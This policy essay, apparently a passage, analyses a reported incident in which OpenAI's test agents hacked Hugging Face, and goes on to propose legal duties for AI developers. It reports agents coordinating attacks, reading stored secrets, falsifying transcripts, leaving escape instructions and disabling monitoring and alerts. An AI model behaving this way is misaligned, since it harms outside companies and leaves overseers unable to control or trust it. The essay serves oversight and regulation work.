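OpenAI then failed to detect the attack on Hugging Face in time. It had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when employees used the models for coding, and much less in research work such as this test. The first alert came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet and six days after they had finished with Hugging Face, and it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

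OpenAI also responded slowly on 19 July, given that the agents could do damage in minutes. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI moved faster the next day. Its responders found the Hugging Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of them while investigating its own breach.

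OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Although hindsight makes the important alert easier to pick out, OpenAI's responders already knew on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, that agents in a hacking test were misusing its internal network.

### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI emphasises that the models were running without the safeguards its customers get. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, as testers usually do when they measure capabilities. In experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. It also tried a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each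 record OpenAI tested.

This is good evidence that a customer's coding agent is much less likely to behave this way. It is a weaker defence of how OpenAI ran the test, because a company that removes a model's safeguards has to rely on containment and monitoring. The blocking filters had to be off, but OpenAI could have kept a monitor running that only alerted staff, since this would not have interfered with the test.

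The hundredfold reduction might not have been enough either. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Reducing the 700 a hundredfold would leave about seven, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face. But most of the 700 joined only after others had shown them how, and seven agents might never have found each other.

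### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. It is isolating its test systems more strictly and using its own models to look for weaknesses in them. On 25 July, it also stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

The changes most relevant to the missed warnings concern who acts on an alarm and how soon. OpenAI now also monitors models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

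Under the new rule, staff would have to justify continuing a test, whereas on 27 June they had to justify stopping it. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff should have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before agents read the stored secrets.

The rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. The June alert was accurate, but a tired engineer could have dismissed it as "only the hacking test". OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It also says it will clarify who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected companies and approve a restart. These promises suggest staff lacked clear enough rules in June.

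OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting it is not a fair test. A better test would be to plant a different kind of misbehaviour and check whether the monitoring detects it. There is already some reason for caution because, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

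### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues were not asked why OpenAI had missed the warnings. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions about the agents, including what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the alert on 19 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so the investigators could neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's account of the June alert.

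Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and the contents of the main message board, and they spoke at some length with nine researchers. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice, partly to fix gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

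Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. Those agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

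OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated these limits when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One critic wrote that the method would "fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another commenter agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and wondered whether it was protecting research secrets. The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", but an earlier METR post had described a fuller investigation that would also cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that, for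 the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how they influence the behaviour.

The investigation was valuable for what it revealed about the agents, but it would be much less useful to a court deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. The court would need records of who saw each warning and what they decided.

### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

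State attorneys general have started to demand those records. In a letter of 3 August from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen of them argued that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left escape instructions for later versions of itself, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. The last request is reasonable because it is conditional, whereas permanently ending such tests would leave OpenAI knowing less about how dangerous its models are.

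On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains 16 requests, which cover the safety measures for the test, how OpenAI discovered the breach, and any concerns about missing procedures. OpenAI had until 14 September to comply, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*.

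Alabama also wants the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* contrasts this with the earlier letter's demand to protect whistleblowers. These employees may be the best witnesses to how far the warnings got inside OpenAI, but other staff might keep quiet if they expect to be named to the government.

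*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

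Bonta's allegations are unproven, and the suit relies on nuisance and deception, so a judge may never decide what reasonable care required. In a negligence suit, the June alert would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen at least some harm outside the test. The case resembles one that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024, in which a company is liable for a test that escapes even though it has released nothing. European regulators might have a weaker case, because the EU's duties may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal research.

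### Could it happen elsewhere?

OpenAI has a point that poor containment is not unique to it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures alone do not show whether staff at either company had seen a warning and let the test continue.

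The OpenAI case shows that a company can have a working alarm, trace it to the right cause and still fail to prevent the harm, so a developer can't demonstrate reasonable care just by listing its monitoring tools. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the public knows about this one partly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. A developer whose agents had broken into a less watchful company might still not know. It could start looking for such break-ins by searching its records for alerts that staff traced to an AI agent and then closed without stopping the agent.

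## How could a law make companies do the work and not only the paperwork?

A law that required only a working alarm would not have made OpenAI stop its hacking test in June. A better law would describe the work in enough detail for an outsider to check that somebody did it, without requiring specific methods that engineers may abandon within a year.

### Three ways to write the duty

A safety duty can prescribe the steps, prescribe the result or, as in Coglianese and Lazer's management-based regulation, leave the planning to each company. A one-sentence version of each for the pharmacy assistant might read like this:

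| Design | Clause |
|---|---|
| Steps | Before each refill order, the ordering software must check the branch's live record and refuse the order if the prescription has expired or a doctor has cancelled it. |
| Result | Branches must not supply medicine on a cancelled prescription more than once in every million refills that the assistant orders. |
| Planning | The chain must list the ways the assistant could harm patients, give each one a control, a test and a named owner, carry out the plan, and correct it within seven days of any failure. |

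An inspector could check the required step in ten minutes by asking for a refill on a fictional patient's cancelled prescription. Rules that require a specific step work when everyone agrees on the safe method and it suits every company. This rule would not prevent a child from getting an adult dose.

The result rule lets the chain choose its method, so its engineers can adopt a better one without asking the legislature. The rule works when somebody can count the failures, as they can here by comparing orders with doctors' cancellations. However, a chain that orders 500,000 refills a month would need six months without a failure to show that it meets the limit. A similar limit would not work for bad advice, because most of it is never discovered.

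The planning rule covers hazards that no legislator has thought of, such as the Spanish word *once* (eleven). Its weakness is that the chain writes its own plan, so the requirement to carry out the plan is essential. Massachusetts has long required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but leaves them free to ignore the plan. That can still work when factories find ways to save money as they plan, but a pharmacy chain that plans for dosing errors will mostly find measures that cost money.

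A law could also combine these designs. It could require a few specific steps for well-understood dangers, set limits on countable failures, and make companies plan for everything else.

### What oil and aviation learned

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and left a loose cover in its place. The night shift should have learned of this through the permit system, but the system had broken down, and they started the pump. Staff had also switched the platform's automatic fire pumps to manual to protect divers in the water. An inspector who checked only that the required equipment was present could still have passed the fire pumps.

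Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster concluded in 1990 that the government's inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case for a regulator to accept or reject, and Britain adopted this system in 1992. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system works, because such disasters were already rare and much else about the industry changed.

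A safety case can also be nearly worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the disaster for the British government, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a paper exercise. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. A regulator could have found both problems quickly by counting the open hazards and asking the adviser to explain one.

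Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency.

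Delegation has an advantage because a company's engineers know its product best, and commercial flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on them. Congress kept the system in 2020 but gave the FAA more control over which employees serve in it and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work. AI regulators are likely to depend on company staff too, at least at first, so those staff need a way to contact the regulator without going through the manager responsible for the launch.

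### Who should pay the auditors?

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

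Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors. A regulator could instead assign an auditor from an approved list and recover the cost through a levy. Developers might reasonably object that the auditor doesn't understand their systems or also works for a competitor. The law could let them reject a candidate for a stated conflict of interest, but if they could reject any number of candidates, they would in effect be choosing their own auditor.

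Competent auditors are scarce. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI auditors. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, writes that the state still has to deal with conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing general-purpose technology. The few qualified experts also tend to move between companies, research groups and government. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists the contributors to a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, SB 53. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports. A law could require auditors to wait a year before joining a company they have audited, though these moves don't show that anyone was biased.

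Even an established auditing profession needs supervision. The board that inspects American financial auditors found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It tends to select riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

### What should they be able to see?

Financial auditors read confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the accounts. AI auditors could do the same with alarm logs and test transcripts.

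To test the pharmacy chain's promise that a pharmacist reads 100 conversations every day, an auditor could pick 30 dates at random and check who opened the conversations and when. If the pharmacist had skipped one day in ten, the chance of finding at least one missed day would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

The check would take a few hours, but it wouldn't show whether the pharmacist was paying attention. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. All the participants had already seen the robot malfunction, yet they all followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one. Htin would hold companies negligent if they put a person in charge of a system without designing the job so that the person can do it well. For example, the pharmacist might have to record a decision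 before seeing the assistant's. An auditor could then slip in fictional dangerous orders and count how many the pharmacist rejects.

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reports doubts that AI oversight is feasible or affordable, and argues that laws like California's become outdated almost immediately. Going out of date is a serious problem for a statute that lists particular hacking tests, but less so for a rule that somebody must respond to an alarm within half an hour, which would still make sense if the company replaced its model every month.

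### Inspectors and the power to stop work

A yearly audit cannot stop an AI agent while it is breaking into another company's systems. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can order an employer to stop the activity at once. The employer can appeal, but the order normally stays in force unless a tribunal suspends it.

There is good evidence that inspections can reduce harm. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar workplaces. However, bad behaviour in a language model is harder for an inspector to see than a missing guard on a saw.

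California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlines recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified. Independent testers would check models during training and development and after release.

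An official who misunderstands the technology could cause harm by turning off a service that patients need, and a government could misuse the power against a company it disliked. Narrowing the power would reduce both dangers. Stopping one hacking test does little harm, while shutting down every product built on the same model could interrupt thousands of businesses. The law could therefore make it easy to stop a test or an internal agent, require stronger evidence before officials shut down a public service, and guarantee an appeal within days.

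### People inside the company

Inspectors and auditors often learn where to look from employees. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the federal securities regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees revealed 41%. Employees may recognise fraud more easily than an inadequate safety test, but the higher share in health care suggests that rewards, as well as protection, encourage employees to report.

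SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an ordinary engineer who notices that nobody is responding to alarms, might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

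In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind for a response. But a public hearing suits people who have already resigned better than engineers who want to keep their jobs.

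Companies fear that employees will reveal trade secrets or use a safety complaint in a personal dispute. Confidential reports to a regulator would largely protect trade secrets, and the regulator could check the facts before acting. The law should protect anyone who works on the system and reports a safety concern, including contractors, and keep their names from the company unless they agree to be named. It should also protect people who make an honest mistake in a report, since an employee rarely has enough access to prove a violation.

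### False statements and honest records

Reading 100 conversations a day would take a pharmacist about three hours and twenty minutes. At $75 an hour, that costs about $91,000 a year. Suppose a chain skips the work, claims to have done it, and has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught each year. The expected fine exceeds the saving only if the fine is more than

$91,000 × 20 = $1.82 million

If random checks raised the chance of being caught to one in two, a fine of $182,000 would be enough. But if a frontier developer gains $50 million by releasing a model a month early, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, even with the same chance of being caught. California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A law could instead make fines rise with revenue, as they do in Europe, and require a named executive to certify the most important statements.

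A company can avoid making false statements by being vague, so the law could require it to report specific facts, such as the number of tests, the number of failures and how long it took to respond to each alarm.

Honest records need some protection too. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. American hospitals can share analyses of medical errors with safety organisations without having to give them to patients' lawyers, but the original medical records remain available in court.

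A similar rule for the pharmacy chain could protect a candid analysis of why its assistant keeps giving wrong doses. The chain might label every embarrassing document a safety analysis, so the protection should exclude original conversations, alerts and decisions, and the regulator should be able to read everything. The law would also have to make companies keep those originals. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep.

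Other proposals would reward documents more directly. Htin suggests that courts presume a developer negligent when its AI system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. Htin would accept, for example, documents showing that the developer followed every step in two parts of the US government's risk framework. BAE's safety case for the Nimrod shows how little such documents can prove. A court should also want evidence from the work itself, such as planted faults that the company's reviewers caught.

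### Should AI engineers need a licence?

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and follow technical and ethical rules, and they could lose their livelihood for falling below a minimum standard of care. Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months and took some from start to use in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors and concluded that none of the tools was ready for real patients.

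A licence would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse such work, and it would still apply at the engineer's next job. The pharmacy's developers would also have a professional body to consult when a manager pressed them to skip the tests in Spanish. But AI still has few agreed methods to examine people on. Licensing could also keep out capable newcomers, and established engineers might write the rules to suit themselves.

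The US national council that prepares engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and discontinued it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so a compulsory one might still work, but the low uptake suggests that legislators should start with something smaller. They could require one qualified person to approve the safety case for any system that can cause serious injury. That person would have the power to refuse and protection from dismissal for refusing.

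### What British politicians want

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It lacks statutory powers to examine models or stop their deployment, and developers do not have to report incidents, submit to independent verification or prove that a model is safe before release. The committee also found too little control over internal use and irreversible releases, inadequate liability and redress, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

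The committee proposes, among other remedies, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Read literally, this duty requires a result, so a developer could take every sensible precaution and still break it. The 1974 workplace safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". An accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This approach would suit AI better because the developer holds most of the evidence. The committee accepts that no single approach is enough and also proposes specific regulations, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

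A duty on developers would also address a complaint in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find the risks. For example, the pharmacy chain may have signed a contract that makes it responsible for faults only the model developer can repair. The chain should still have duties of its own, because it runs the branches.

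On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed independent verification and rapid incident reporting, and said that experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee, writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that these principles echo the committee's report. The principles are not yet law, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could set conditions for selling models in the country, but inspecting a training run in California would be harder.

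### What Californians want

California already has a law, and the main dispute is over how much to trust it. The Carnegie study supports a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Its contributors think this can produce evidence for later rules while the technology changes quickly. They say the result will depend on decisions such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports officials should read first.

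Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is largely right, because the state can demand documents once it suspects a company, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check companies that aren't under suspicion. The Carnegie contributors also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

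Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while frontier models are being trained or evaluated, and better cybersecurity throughout development. It had already started that kind of monitoring, so the rule would cost OpenAI less than a competitor that had not. The rule is still good because it covers the part of OpenAI's work that the company had monitored least.

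On 7 December, Californian legislators introduced AB 1, a bill that would put outside evaluators inside frontier companies, strengthen enforcement and add emergency shutdown powers. It would also lower SB 53's computing threshold tenfold. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both AB 1 and a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which could limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and delay their use of new models in that research. Evaluators working inside a company could learn of an alarm the same day. They might also adopt the company's views, so a regulator should rotate them and employ or pay them itself.

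### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

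David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and a waiting period could keep the current leaders ahead. Mowshowitz replies that bills of this kind restrict only the frontier companies and would put them at a disadvantage.

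Both arguments depend on the details of the rule. A rule that applies only above a high threshold has little effect on a small firm until the firm approaches that threshold. A rule that accepts only expensive tests from two or three approved suppliers could keep competitors out permanently. Legislators can reduce this danger by letting the regulator set the tests, publishing the companies' comments on drafts, and reviewing the thresholds on a fixed date. Support from Anthropic or OpenAI is a reason to read a clause carefully, but it doesn't make the clause wrong.

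### A duty of care for chatbots

Most of these proposals concern frontier models and would not cover the pharmacy assistant as a product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or operate chatbots. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results.

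The argument is that voluntary safeguards can disappear when they conflict with a company's business, and that teenagers may move to services with fewer of them. About 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use or interact with AI, and 24% do so daily. The group thinks a required risk assessment would probably have caught the failures that a children's charity found in ChatGPT for Teens, which did not reliably direct young people in crisis to help. That is plausible, but a company could run a weak assessment and miss them.

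Limiting the duty to minors makes it easier to test, since a regulator can specify conversations about self-harm or eating disorders and examine the answers. Companies might respond by excluding children or demanding identity documents from everyone. The duty would also protect the feverish child better than the adult on blood thinners, although the pharmacy would need much the same tests for both. Opposition to a broader duty can be strong enough to get it repealed before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado.

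### What would it cost?

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from Europe and predate today's AI agents. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that complying with the proposed AI Act would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. A study for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

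Costs like these weigh most heavily on small firms. The lower set-up figure is nearly 10% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million, and 0.04% for one that takes in €500 million. Privacy law gives some idea of what can happen. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that Europe's privacy regulation led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that new launches fell by half. Some of those apps would have been useful, though others may have been no great loss.

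A regulator could help small firms by publishing free hazard lists, test questions and a fictional pharmacy to test their systems on. It could also require more safety work for more dangerous systems. An assistant that only gives opening hours needs almost no controls, while one that sends orders for painkillers needs proper controls even if only three people built it, because its mistakes can injure patients just as badly as a large company's.

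A duty to monitor every copy of a model would in effect ban developers from releasing open weights. If whoever runs the model had to monitor it instead, the developer would pay mainly for more testing before publication. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of that cost, but it should be very low for a small research model if the law covers only models above a threshold of capability or computing power.

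### Clauses an inspector could test

| Clause | How to check it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every severe hazard has a control, a dated test and a named owner before release | Pick 20 hazards at random and ask for the test records | Food safety and pollution planning; the Nimrod review |
| A severe alarm stops the work unless a named person shows within 30 minutes that it is false | Hold an unannounced drill and time the response | OpenAI's June alert |
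| Monitoring covers training, testing and internal use | Compare the agents running with the agents monitored | The Hugging Face breach |
| Test reports give the attempts, the failures and the share of planted faults that testers found | Recount a sample from the transcripts | Statistics; gaps in published AI tests |
| The regulator assigns and pays auditors, and rechecks some of their work | Compare the original and repeated results | The Gujarat experiment |
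| Inspectors can arrive unannounced and stop a specific dangerous activity | Review the inspectors' orders and the appeals | Californian workplace inspections |
| Anyone who works on the system can report to the regulator in confidence | Ask staff and contractors whether they know how | Corporate fraud research; the 737 MAX |
| Companies keep original logs, and candid safety analyses have limited legal protection | Request the logs behind a random sample of alerts | Aviation and hospital reporting |

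The clauses on auditors, inspectors, confidential reports and protected analyses rest on analogy alone. The experiments on auditors and inspectors are strong, but they took place in factories and workplaces, where inspectors could measure smoke or count injuries. The hazard clause has a little more support, because researchers have found plausible hazards in AI companies through hazard analysis, but nobody has shown that finding them reduced harm. The clauses on alarms and internal monitoring rest mainly on one well-documented AI breach. The reporting clause depends least on analogy, since nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of tests.

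A regulator could improve this evidence while introducing the law. If it had enough auditors for only half of the medical chatbots in the first year, it could randomly choose which half to audit, plant the same faults in all the chatbots, and compare how many faults companies caught in the audited and unaudited groups.
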